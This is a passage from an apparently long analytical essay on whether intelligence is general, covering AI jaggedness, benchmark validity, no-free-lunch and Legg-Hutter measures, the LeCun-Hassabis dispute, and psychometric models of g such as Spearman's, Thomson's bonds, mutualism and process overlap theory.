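Mitchell wrote in June 2026 that models were still jagged and that their puzzling failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed." One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 whatever the kiwis' size, but the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one.

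That evidence is weaker for current models than for older ones. The Apple tests date from 2025 or earlier, and Mitchell's other test results are older still, so a particular failure may have since disappeared. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) also describes large systems as strong in code and algebra and brittle in long-term planning, but it assumes this unevenness as the starting point for a mathematical theory. The sources from 2026 support the view that jaggedness persists, but they don't show whether it has grown or shrunk over the past two years.

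Mitchell also writes that one kind of skill can often predict similar skills in humans, but that "this is not the case in the jagged landscape of AI." Taken literally, this is too strong, because Zhou and colleagues could predict a good deal about their models' errors from human ratings of difficulty. However, they could not predict those errors with the near-certainty that we can have about a person.

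### What a benchmark's name promises

The same habit of inference affects how people read test results. In 2024 a *Nature* headline announced that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The claim was based on benchmarks such as "reading comprehension" and "visual commonsense reasoning", which their makers named after the general abilities they hoped to measure. Mitchell replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* that beating humans on such a benchmark is different from beating them at the ability.

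She gives four reasons why a high score may mislead. The questions and answers may have been in the system's training data. The system may have learned from very similar questions and be reusing their patterns. It may have found a shortcut. For example, a network that seemed to recognise skin cancer relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in doctors' pictures of malignant growths. Finally, the score may not predict performance outside the test the way it does for humans.

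The last reason can apply even when the test is fair and the system takes no shortcuts. A school can learn about a pupil from a short reading test because pupils who do well on it can usually also follow a recipe or understand a letter from the bank. Such links between abilities in people may not hold for machines, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue about IQ-style puzzles.

Mitchell warns that we cannot tell from a benchmark's name which abilities a system has. A system that has memorised the answers may have learned no reading ability, narrow or general, while another may have a broad ability that the benchmark measures badly. Her warning therefore doesn't imply that every benchmark measures a separate narrow ability.

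### Divisions that may not exist

People would notice no hidden divisions in intelligence whether there were thousands or none, so these surprises are not evidence that it is a bundle of narrow abilities. Similarly, a colour-blind man who sees no difference between two jumpers can't conclude that they are different colours. Instinct blindness explains why people might miss a division, but evidence that the division exists has to come from elsewhere, such as a patient who has lost one ability and kept the other.

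People can also mistake related abilities for separate ones. When participants in the study by Vafa and colleagues saw a good answer to a law question and left their estimate for a chemistry question unchanged, they may have overlooked a real connection. If models that do well in law also tend to do well in chemistry, the law answer was some evidence, though weak, of how the model would do in chemistry. Whether participants were right to leave their estimate unchanged therefore depends on whether the two abilities are related.

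The claim that people cannot tell these abilities apart can only mean that they miss the divisions without help, because anyone who can name a hidden division has found some way of detecting it. Cosmides and Tooby argue that researchers can use a theory of what a mental mechanism evolved to do to work out where to look for it, and they present their own experiments on cheating as an example.

People can tell many abilities apart without any theory, because everyone has met people who have one ability and lack another. Parents, for example, are not surprised when a child who reads early is slow to learn to swim. The trivia workers were drawing on this kind of experience when they gave their partners different scores for art and mathematics.

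People are much less reliable at judging abilities that nearly every adult has together, such as adding long numbers and adding short ones. This mistake may not last, because people's expectations could change as they come to understand language models better, as Vafa and colleagues note. In the trivia experiment, the workers adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the sixteenth set, they still had not learned their partners' strengths and weaknesses accurately. But sixteen sets of trivia is far less practice than using the same chatbot at work every day for a year.

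## Is human intelligence general, and over which tasks?

LeCun claims that human generality is an illusion. In Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he says that people are general over the problems they can imagine, but that there are many they cannot. Nobody thinks of setting those problems, so even years of work with a chatbot would not reveal them. LeCun says there are "lots of mathematical arguments" for his claim. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996.

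### No free lunch

Suppose a box has three buttons, and each button either lights a lamp (1) or does nothing (0). There are eight ways to wire the box, from 000 to 111. A learner presses the first two buttons and has to predict what the third does. If the first two both light the lamp, the wiring must be 110 or 111, and either prediction is right for one of these and wrong for the other. The same is true if the first two buttons give 00, 01 or 10, so any rule the learner follows gives the right answer for exactly four of the eight wirings.

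The theorem extends this to any number of inputs and any method of learning, if every possible task has equal weight. People often use it to argue that no general-purpose learning method exists. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that equal weighting already assumes that the examples a learner has seen are no evidence about the ones it has not seen. On that assumption, even a child who has learned to carry would do no better than chance on the hidden sums, because addition is only one of the possible tables matching the visible half.

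When tasks are weighted unequally, some learners do better than others. Suppose a factory wires half its boxes with all three buttons alike, 000 and 111 in equal numbers, and divides the rest equally among the other six wirings. A learner who expects the third button to match whenever the first two agree predicts it correctly for two-thirds of the boxes. A learner who expects the opposite is correct for one-third. So a learner can be general over a particular weighting of tasks, though none is general over all possible tasks weighted equally.

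Weighting all possible tasks equally is also a poor description of the tasks people face. If we write a task's correct answers as a string of zeros and ones, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Nearly all possible tasks therefore have no rule much shorter than their full list of answers, and the only way to do them is to store that list. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real-world problems share a lot of structure, and that a learner's failures on problems it never meets don't matter in practice.

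### Giving simple tasks more weight

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that covers every environment a computer could simulate but gives simpler ones more weight. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum Σ runs over all environments, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about a millionth.

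The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language (or reference machine) used. Suppose that noughts and crosses takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 20, though real descriptions would be much longer. An agent that plays only noughts and crosses perfectly then scores about a thousand times as high as one that plays only chess perfectly. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess could have the shorter description, which would reverse the ranking. Any two general-purpose languages agree on program length to within a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can include a translator for the other. But a difference of a hundred bits would change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so anyone using Legg and Hutter's formula still has to choose the weights by choosing a language. In general, K also can't be computed exactly.

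Goldfeder and colleagues reject this as a goal for AI. They argue that no system with finite resources could do well over such a vast set of tasks, because a finite amount of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. That is true if every task gets an equal share. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the weights add up to a finite total, so a finite number of environments carries nearly all the weight, and a system can concentrate on those. Doing well in them may still be far too hard, but not because the number of tasks is infinite.

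### Specialised but adaptable

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that calling humans general is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then cite humans as its best example. In their view, evolution specialised humans for survival in the physical world, and we adapt impressively within the range of tasks we evolved to address but not far outside it. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest chess player of all time but is no match for the best computers. They conclude he is good at chess only by human standards.

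The comparison shows that human chess ability has a low ceiling, but it doesn't show that people can learn only a narrow range of tasks. A decathlete who loses every event to a specialist can still compete in all ten. Carlsen learned chess, and other people learn chemistry and plumbing, though natural selection had no chance to prepare anyone for them. Either all of these count as tasks "we evolved to address", in which case the range of such tasks is very wide, or people can adapt well outside that range.

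Calling human intelligence general is circular if "general" is defined as "human-like", but we can avoid this by starting with clear examples and asking what they have in common. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument of this kind, in which humans are a clear case of general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, despite its superhuman arithmetic. The obvious difference is that humans can handle many more kinds of problem.

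LeCun has another mathematical argument, based on vision. Suppose the visual system receives a million signals, each on or off, and has to sort every pattern into "yes" or "no". With three signals, there would be 8 patterns and 256 ways to sort them. With a million, there are 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them. The brain can carry out only a tiny fraction of these sortings, so LeCun calls it ridiculously specialised.

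But nearly all of those functions can be computed only with a table that has an entry for every pattern, and that table, like Block's list of conversations, would be too large to fit in the universe. By this argument, neither humans nor any machine we could build is universal. We can't use it to judge whether humans are more general than a calculator, since both can compute practically none of the functions.

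We know about some of our blind spots, and can evidently imagine many problems that we cannot solve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list several things that humans cannot do, including detecting electrical fields in water and calculating a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They also note that our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or at the centre of a star.

### What LeCun and Hassabis disagree about

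In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect." According to The Decoder, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also argued that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program.

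Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. LeCun uses it for something no finite system could be, while Hassabis uses it for a very wide range. In a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun said that he hated the term AGI, suggested "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead, and said that human-level AI was possible. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that LeCun expects machines to surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent, which would satisfy most people's definition of AGI.

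Ordinary English allows us to describe human intelligence as general "in a limited sense", just as we call a hospital general even though it treats only people. Goldfeder and colleagues, however, call this description a contradiction.

Researchers disagree about whether an idealised brain tells us anything about actual ones. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that, even if brains are approximately Turing machines, real people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is the stronger one. An old desktop computer is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. A clerk with enough paper could carry out any program by hand without understanding what it was for. Following instructions is very different from working out which instructions will solve a new problem.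 And with unlimited time and data, even a crude program that tried one rule after another would learn a great deal.

Hassabis's other argument is stronger. He finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. These inventions are evidence of what people can do with their actual memories and lifetimes, and they count against the idea that people can adapt only to tasks like those their ancestors faced. But they don't refute LeCun's claim about unimaginable problems, because people can imagine anything they invent.

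They may also disagree about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to specialise because they expect a system to improve more if it concentrates on a narrower task than if it also has to cover "additional unrelated tasks." That is plausible if the extra tasks really are unrelated, but if practice on them helps with the main task, leaving them out also loses that benefit. The recommendation therefore depends on how much practice on one task improves performance on others.

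### General compared with what?

Another defence of human generality compares people with chimpanzees instead of testing them against every possible problem. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, largely by instinct. Humans have learned to build dams, hives, skyscrapers and space probes without an instinct for any of them. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, have learned nothing like this variety. Its proponents infer that humans have some set of abilities that helps them learn a very wide range of things. On this view, humans are significantly more general than other apes, though not perfectly general, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus.

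*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), a blog post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, prompted a similar argument. Armstrong thought general intelligence was possible but perhaps much harder to achieve than people assumed. He wrote that humans are very far from general, since we would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated Turing machine picked at random. Wei Dai replied in the comments that nothing with limited computing power could do that. He asked how Armstrong would explain people's ability to specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution could produce a specialist in any of them.

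Armstrong answered that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot, and that human society took a long time to become as powerful as it is now. This is a good objection to crediting one brain with space probes, because no individual invented the mathematics, metallurgy and computing that a probe requires. But a chimpanzee raised among engineers doesn't learn engineering, so culture cannot explain the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees.

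Armstrong also gave a small model of how a specialised mind could be more powerful than a general one. In it, a mind has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored up to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. If minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most lopsided mind is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. The result depends on the assumption about effort and on another, that specialists do not combine well. In the model, merging a social specialist with a spatial one gives only (21, 21, 5), a power of 2,205. If each kept its strength, the merged mind would score (100, 100, 5), a power of 50,000.

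The model shows that general intelligence could be a poor investment, but doesn't provide evidence that it is one. Armstrong's evidence was the record of AI up to 2014, when separate systems played chess, answered quiz questions and drove cars. That evidence seems weaker now that a single language model can write essays, solve algebra problems and plan a rail trip.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer a way to compare minds without treating either humans or Turing machines as the standard. They reject what they call the linear model, which puts narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence on a single scale. They call intelligence "familiar" if it has roughly the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that we expect, and "strange" if it does not. A strange system may combine superhuman performance with errors that few humans would make, so one silly mistake doesn't prove that it lacks general intelligence.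 They say that a human who judges a language model by its performance in a desert without power is like a dolphin that judges humans by how well they echolocate.

They still allow some comparisons of range, and accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness." Changing the weights could reverse the ranking of Ana and Ben, but is very unlikely to reverse that of a person and a chess program. A person and a current language model are harder to compare, because each can do many things the other cannot.

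### Measuring the generality of one agent

A general factor describes a group of test-takers and does not measure how general any one of them is. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) proposes a measure of generality for a single agent. He compares two agents that both average 0.8 over five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the other scores 1 on four and 0 on the fifth. That 0 could mean that the second agent is less general, or only that the fifth task is very hard. He therefore tests whether an agent can do all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. An agent with limited resources could pass this test, even though it could never do every task.

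Let s(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent can do. The measure then takes four steps:

- capability C = ∫ s(h) dh, the area under the agent's curve
- moment M = ∫ h × s(h) dh, which is larger when the successes are on harder tasks
- spread = √(2M − C²)
- generality = 1 / spread

For an agent that does everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, 2M equals C², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Here are three imaginary agents with the same capability on tasks of difficulty 0 to 10:

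| What the agent can do | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| No task up to difficulty 5, every task above | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

The agent in the second row might solve every word puzzle and no number puzzle. Two simple programs for continuing series of letters had a milder version of this problem. They continued some difficult series that followed a regular alphabetical step, but failed on easy ones with other patterns. They were less general than most of the 48 people who took the same test.

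This measure of generality can also differ sharply from a general factor. When 496 people attempted 23 mazes, no single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance in their results. Yet some of them were very general by this measure, because they consistently solved the easier mazes and failed mainly on the harder ones.

The measure still depends on which tasks are chosen and how the tester measures their difficulty. A program tested only on chess could score as perfectly general. Hernández-Orallo allows testers to base difficulty either on the task itself, such as the number of steps it requires, or on how often a population fails at it. If the population is human, machines that tend to fail at different tasks from people will almost automatically look less general than people, because human failures set the difficulty scale. Measuring difficulty from the task avoids this bias,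 but the tester must then decide how to compare different kinds of task, such as how many steps of arithmetic are as hard as recognising a face.

### A narrow range can still be one ability

The range of tasks someone or something can do doesn't show whether it uses one ability or many. The school method of addition solves only sums, yet it is one procedure. A bat's echolocation is useless for algebra, but the bat may still use a single system to catch moths and avoid trees. The imaginary machine with ten thousand procedures could do a wide range of tasks, but it used very many abilities to do them.

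The no-free-lunch theorem is compatible with general intelligence being either one ability or many narrow ones. It implies that a learner can beat chance only if its assumptions suit the tasks it meets, but the learner could have thousands of separate assumptions or a single broad one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* cites theoretical work in which a preference for simple rules is enough to learn from any data that simple rules describe. An ideal learner with this preference would fail at nearly all possible tasks, as humans do, but would use the same assumption for every task it could learn. Real brains may work quite differently, but their failure at most possible tasks is not evidence that they do.

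## Do correlated test scores in people show a single ability?

Correlations between test scores are the main evidence offered for a single general ability. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman reported that children's marks in different school subjects were positively correlated, a pattern called a positive manifold. Their ability to tell musical pitches apart also correlated with their marks, but less strongly.

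Spearman explained the pattern by a single general factor. If the tests share nothing else, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Tests 1 and 2 then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and tests 3 and 4 at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and these two correlations multiply to 0.3024. The correlations between tests 1 and 3 (0.63) and tests 2 and 4 (0.48) have the same product, because each product contains all four loadings once. Psychologists call these comparisons tetrads, and the products were nearly equal in Spearman's data.

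In larger and more varied sets of tests, a single general factor, g, does not fully explain the correlations. Two vocabulary tests, for instance, usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict. The statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes in *g, a Statistical Myth* that the evidence has refuted Spearman's original theory. Defenders of g have replaced that theory with hierarchical ones. The best known, published by John Carroll in 1993, is based on a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets. It has many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones such as memory, speed and acquired knowledge in the middle, and g at the top.

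Shalizi also argues that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, which makes positive correlations among the tests inevitable. This may well inflate the correlations in modern test batteries. But Spearman found the same pattern in school subjects such as classics and mathematics, which nobody designed to correlate.

The psychologist Ian Deary estimates that g accounts for about 40–50% of the variance in a varied battery of tests. Half or more of the differences between people on a typical test therefore come from other sources, such as the broad abilities in Carroll's middle level, skills specific to the test, and luck.

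### Do different batteries find the same g?

Blair Fix's objection about the choice of tasks matters in practice. Floyd (2013) points out that an intelligence test typically has room for no more than ten tasks and that different tests use different ones, so their general factors could differ too.

Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested whether different test batteries yield the same g factor. They gave three batteries, with 42 tests in all, to 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart or the spouses of such twins. The tests included mental rotation, spelling, remembering pictures and working out how people in a family tree were related, and no two batteries shared a task. The researchers inferred a g factor from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the finding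 with five batteries.

These figures are for the inferred factors, from which the statistical model has removed luck and whatever is specific to each test. People's actual total scores would agree less closely. The results of Johnson and colleagues show that the general factors behind scores on different batteries can be practically identical, although Shalizi's essay claims that general factors calculated from different batteries will agree only "by sheer luck". He is right if he means perfect agreement between the calculated scores.

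However, they do not fully answer Fix's argument. The researchers left out six tests from one battery, including tests of drawing, aiming, hearing and originality, to save time and avoid duplication. They also dropped a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not think it was directly relevant to cognitive ability. Fix says that intelligence tests ignore skills like these, so the three batteries could still be neighbours on a much longer chain of tasks.

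The g factor also leaves much of the variability in mental ability unexplained. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it accounts for perhaps half. On average, g accounts for about 38% of the variance in a single test, which we calculated by squaring the g loadings they list for the 42 tests and taking the mean.

### Thomson's model

Godfrey Thomson, Spearman's most persistent critic, first challenged g by using dice to produce scores that had Spearman's pattern of correlations but no general factor behind them. He did not oppose testing, and according to *An intelligent Scotland*, his one-room research group in Edinburgh distributed more than a million tests in a single year.

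In his mature theory, the mind contains a large number, N, of independent elements, which he called bonds. He left open what they were and suggested genes, pieces of information, skills and habits of thought. Each test uses some of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths. Suppose that every element has a variance of 1 across people, and that test i uses any given element with probability pᵢ. The correlation between two tests then follows in three steps:

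- Test i uses about Npᵢ elements. The variances of independent elements add up, so the variance of its scores is about Npᵢ.
- Tests i and j both use a given element with probability pᵢpⱼ, so they share about Npᵢpⱼ elements. Only shared elements make the scores vary together, so the covariance (the correlation before rescaling) is about Npᵢpⱼ.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together, Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ), which simplifies to √(pᵢpⱼ).

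A single factor with a loading of √pᵢ on each test would produce the same correlations. For example, four tests that use elements with probabilities of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 have the same correlations, and therefore the same tetrads, as the four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

If ten tests each use half of the elements, every pair correlates at 0.5. The first principal component then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variance. Yet the chance that all ten tests use a given element is only 1 in 1,024. In a pool of 1,000 elements, all ten tests would share about one, and it would account for about 0.2% of the variance in each test.

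Shalizi's simulation with 2,766 abilities is a version of this model. He used eleven tests, the same number as in a well-known adult intelligence scale, and only three of the abilities contributed to all eleven. A single factor still accounted for 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new random choices, a single factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average.

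Thomson's model also predicts that different batteries will yield the same g. If a psychologist draws a second battery from the same pool, each of its tests will correlate with each test in the first battery at √(pᵢpⱼ). A single factor running through both batteries would produce the same correlations, so the two g factors would appear identical. The results from Johnson and colleagues therefore fit Thomson's model as well as Spearman's.

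Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived Thomson's model and agreed with him that the data do not require Spearman's interpretation. Better fit statistics would not help to choose between Thomson's model and Spearman's, because they measure how closely a model's predicted correlations match those in the data, and both models predict the same correlations. A later paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, calls the models "statistically indistinguishable" even though they imply very different things about how the brain works.

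### How narrow are Thomson's elements?

Thomson's model shows that correlated test scores need not have a single cause, but it offers little support to the idea that the mind is a collection of narrow abilities. When tests correlate at 0.5, each element in the model serves about half of all tests, and any two tests share about half their elements. If each element served only one test in a hundred, the tests would correlate at 0.01. A mind built as Thomson described would have no general ability, but it would not have separate mechanisms for different tasks either, because those tasks would share many of their parts.

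Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, goes further, arguing that Thomson assumed what he was trying to explain away, because his bonds can contribute to any test and are therefore small pieces of general ability. He is right that the bonds have to be versatile. But a bond that helps with half of all tests is still not a cause that affects all of them, and a person can have any combination of strong and weak bonds. We still don't know whether one thing or many things make some people better than others at most tests.

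Tredoux has a stronger objection to the model as an account of thinking, which is that adding up the strengths of independent bonds leaves out how someone solves a problem with several steps. The person has to divide the problem up, do the steps in order and combine the results. Shalizi says he doesn't mean the model as a serious description of how thought works. He thinks its biggest problem is that it fits a single factor too well, since scores from real intelligence tests fail the statistical test that his simulated scores passed. A realistic version would need groups of elements that related tests share more often.

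### Abilities that help one another grow

In another model, tests need not share any elements at all. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, suggest that abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated during childhood because each helps the others to develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. The researchers call this mutualism, a term from ecology, and use an equation that ecologists apply to species that benefit one another:

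dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level on ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing. The parameter aᵢ sets the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach on its own, perhaps set by the size of the brain system behind it. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its limit, and the second part sums the help from all the other abilities.

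Growth stops when the two parts add up to zero, which gives:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

An adult's level on each ability is therefore its own limit plus the help it gets from the rest. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent of one another, and every M was 0.05. If we solve the sixteen equations together, each level comes to:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen limits) / 1.05

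The average level is 12, four times what the abilities would reach alone. Because the sum of the limits affects all sixteen levels, any two correlate at about 0.51. In the simulation, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the scores well. When the abilities did not help each other, the correlations vanished.

People can reach the same sum of limits in different ways, so the sum isn't just g under another name. One person may have unusually high limits for memory, another for language, and a third may have no low ones. The sum may be like a cost-of-living index, to use Thomson's comparison, which summarises prices but doesn't make them rise. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that if mutualism is correct, g is such an index, with no causal role, and it is useless to search for its place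 in the brain or the genes.

Mutualism can also reproduce a hierarchy like Carroll's. When the researchers divided the sixteen abilities into four groups and made abilities help each other more within groups (0.08) than between them (0.02), the simulated scores showed four group factors with a general factor above them. The positive manifold remained when about a fifth of the links were harmful, as they might be if practising one skill leaves a child less time for another.

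The researchers chose these amounts of help for the simulation and did not measure them in children. One way to test the model is to see whether correlations between abilities strengthen with age. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for this in 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. The general factor became slightly stronger up to about age ten, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from age groups taking different numbers of tests. The paper concludes that the data do not confirm mutualism, though it warns of important limitations.

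Van der Maas and colleagues had already suggested that g might form very early and then stay stable, and showed that their model could produce this if every M were 0.065 instead of 0.05. With that value, the calculation above gives a correlation of 0.99 between any two abilities, before measurement error. Real tests correlate far less strongly. Links of unequal strength might avoid the problem, but with equal links the model fits the evidence on age only if the abilities are almost perfectly correlated.

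### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016 and credited Thomson as an influence. In their theory, a test draws on processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes, and on executive processes, which hold information in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Different tests use different sets of executive processes, but these sets overlap much more than the sets of specific processes do.

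The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the parts combine. In Thomson's model a strong element makes up for a weak one, because the score is a sum. In process overlap theory, a person needs both kinds of process to solve a problem, so a strength in one cannot fully compensate for a weakness in the other. A simplified version of the idea is:

chance of solving a problem = E × S

E is the chance that a person's executive processes are good enough for the problem, and S is the chance that their specific processes are. Suppose Tom and Maria are equally good with words (S = 0.9) and with shapes (S = 0.7), but E is 0.4 for Tom and 0.9 for Maria. Tom solves 36% of the word problems and 28% of the shape problems, while Maria solves 81% and 63%. Maria does better on both tests only because her executive processes are more likely to be good enough.

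If every test used the same executive process, E would be g. Kovacs and Conway deny that there is one such process, because E stands for a different combination of executive processes in each test. Their theory fits Shalizi's observation that, if g corresponds to anything in cognitive psychology, it is working memory capacity. But the more the combinations overlap, the less they differ from a single process, and the closer the theory comes to Spearman's.

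The theory predicts that test scores should correlate more strongly among people with weak executive processes, because the same weakness lowers all their scores. The evidence is mixed. Van der Maas and colleagues cite studies that found a stronger g in groups with low IQs, but note that other studies have not replicated this consistently.

### The case for a common cause

Arthur Jensen, who wrote *The g Factor* (1998), was a leading defender of g. Much of his case rested on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences. Haworth (2009) notes that dozens of family, twin and adoption studies have found g to be substantially heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues give a range of 0.5 to 0.8 from twin studies, while Shalizi prefers an estimate of 0.34 for IQ, which counts only additive genetic effects.

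Shalizi argues that the exact figure doesn't matter, because a sum of unrelated heritable traits is also heritable. Height and blood fat levels are both heritable, so their sum would be too, but nobody would think it measured a single thing. The same is true of a sum of Thomson's elements or of the limits in the mutualism model. Finding that the same genes affect both vocabulary and memory would not settle whether there is a single ability either. In Thomson's model, the two tests could share the elements that those genes influence, and under mutualism, a gene that raised only the limit for memory would eventually improve vocabulary as well.

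In several data sets, Jensen found that the tests with the highest g loadings also tended to have the highest heritability, with correlations above 0.5. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern with their mutualism model only by assuming that the genetic influences on different abilities were weakly correlated from the start, and they admit that correlated limits on abilities undermine the idea behind the model. Other researchers have criticised Jensen's statistical method, but if the pattern is real, it is evidence for at least a small shared genetic cause.

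Defenders of g also cite its predictive value. According to de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020), people's scores on cognitive tests are associated with their later education, social and economic position, health and length of life. These associations are a good reason to measure g and are hard to reconcile with the view that the tests measure nothing important. But a composite score can predict well without measuring a single ability. Similarly, a household's total wealth predicts whether it can pay an unexpected bill, though that wealth may consist of an unrelated house, pension and shares.

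Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck also raised three objections to Thomson's sampling theory. The first is that some very narrow tests have high g loadings. In the data from Johnson and colleagues, a multiple-choice test of synonyms had a loading of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for Raven's matrices, a set of abstract puzzles that many people consider the purest measure of g. By Thomson's formula, the synonym test must use 0.82², or about two-thirds, of all the elements in the pool. It is hard to believe that people use so many in the few seconds it takes to choose a synonym. It is more plausible if we include all those used in learning the words over many years, as Thomson's broad definition of a bond allows.

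Eysenck (1987) made a similar point using reaction times. Tredoux reports that he thought results from very simple tasks made sampling unlikely. If people who respond quickly to a simple signal also tend to score high on difficult tests, it is probably not because the simple task uses a large part of the mind. Processing speed could be a common cause of both.

The second objection is that some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while some that seem closely related do not. For example, searching a display for a target correlates highly with checking whether a target was in a list one has just memorised, but repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. This is unsurprising in the random version of Thomson's model, where two tests that each use 30% of the elements correlate at 0.3, however similar they look. But that version can't be right, because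 it produces no group factors and real scores have them. If similar tests instead share extra elements, the model needs an explanation of why the two digit tests share so few.

The third objection is that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas losing randomly scattered elements should lower all scores. But elements that work together might lie close together in the brain, and Thomson allowed for several separate pools of elements.

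These objections are effective against the claim that tests draw on elements purely at random, but much weaker against the general idea that tests share some of their parts. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that even Jensen conceded that g might not correspond to any one process, and that his reasons resembled the sampling theory he had rejected.

### What evidence could decide?

The most direct evidence for a single cause would be a biological measure that closely matched g. Researchers have proposed several candidates, including brain size, processing speed and the efficiency of nerve cells, but van der Maas and colleagues say that none is generally accepted as the single cause. Tredoux gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence in adults, which would account for about 16% of the variance. That is a sizeable share, but it leaves most of the variance unexplained.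 Researchers' failure to find a closer match is some evidence against a single cause, though a combination of many small biological differences would be hard to find even if it affected every ability.

In his notes, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking at patterns in people's scores other than correlations. Suppose we could remove all luck from the scores on three tests and plot each person as a point in three dimensions. The points would lie along a line if a single factor determined the remaining scores, but would scatter in every direction under Thomson's model. Shalizi presents this only as an idea someone might pursue, and it would not distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's own theory, which allowed for a lasting ability specific to each test. Those abilities would scatter the points too.

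If mutualism is right, studies that follow children over several years should find that seven-year-olds with large vocabularies later improve more at reasoning than those who reason equally well at seven but know fewer words. A single cause, g, could produce the same result. A reasoning test measures g imperfectly, so among children with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies would tend to have higher g and therefore do better on later reasoning tests.

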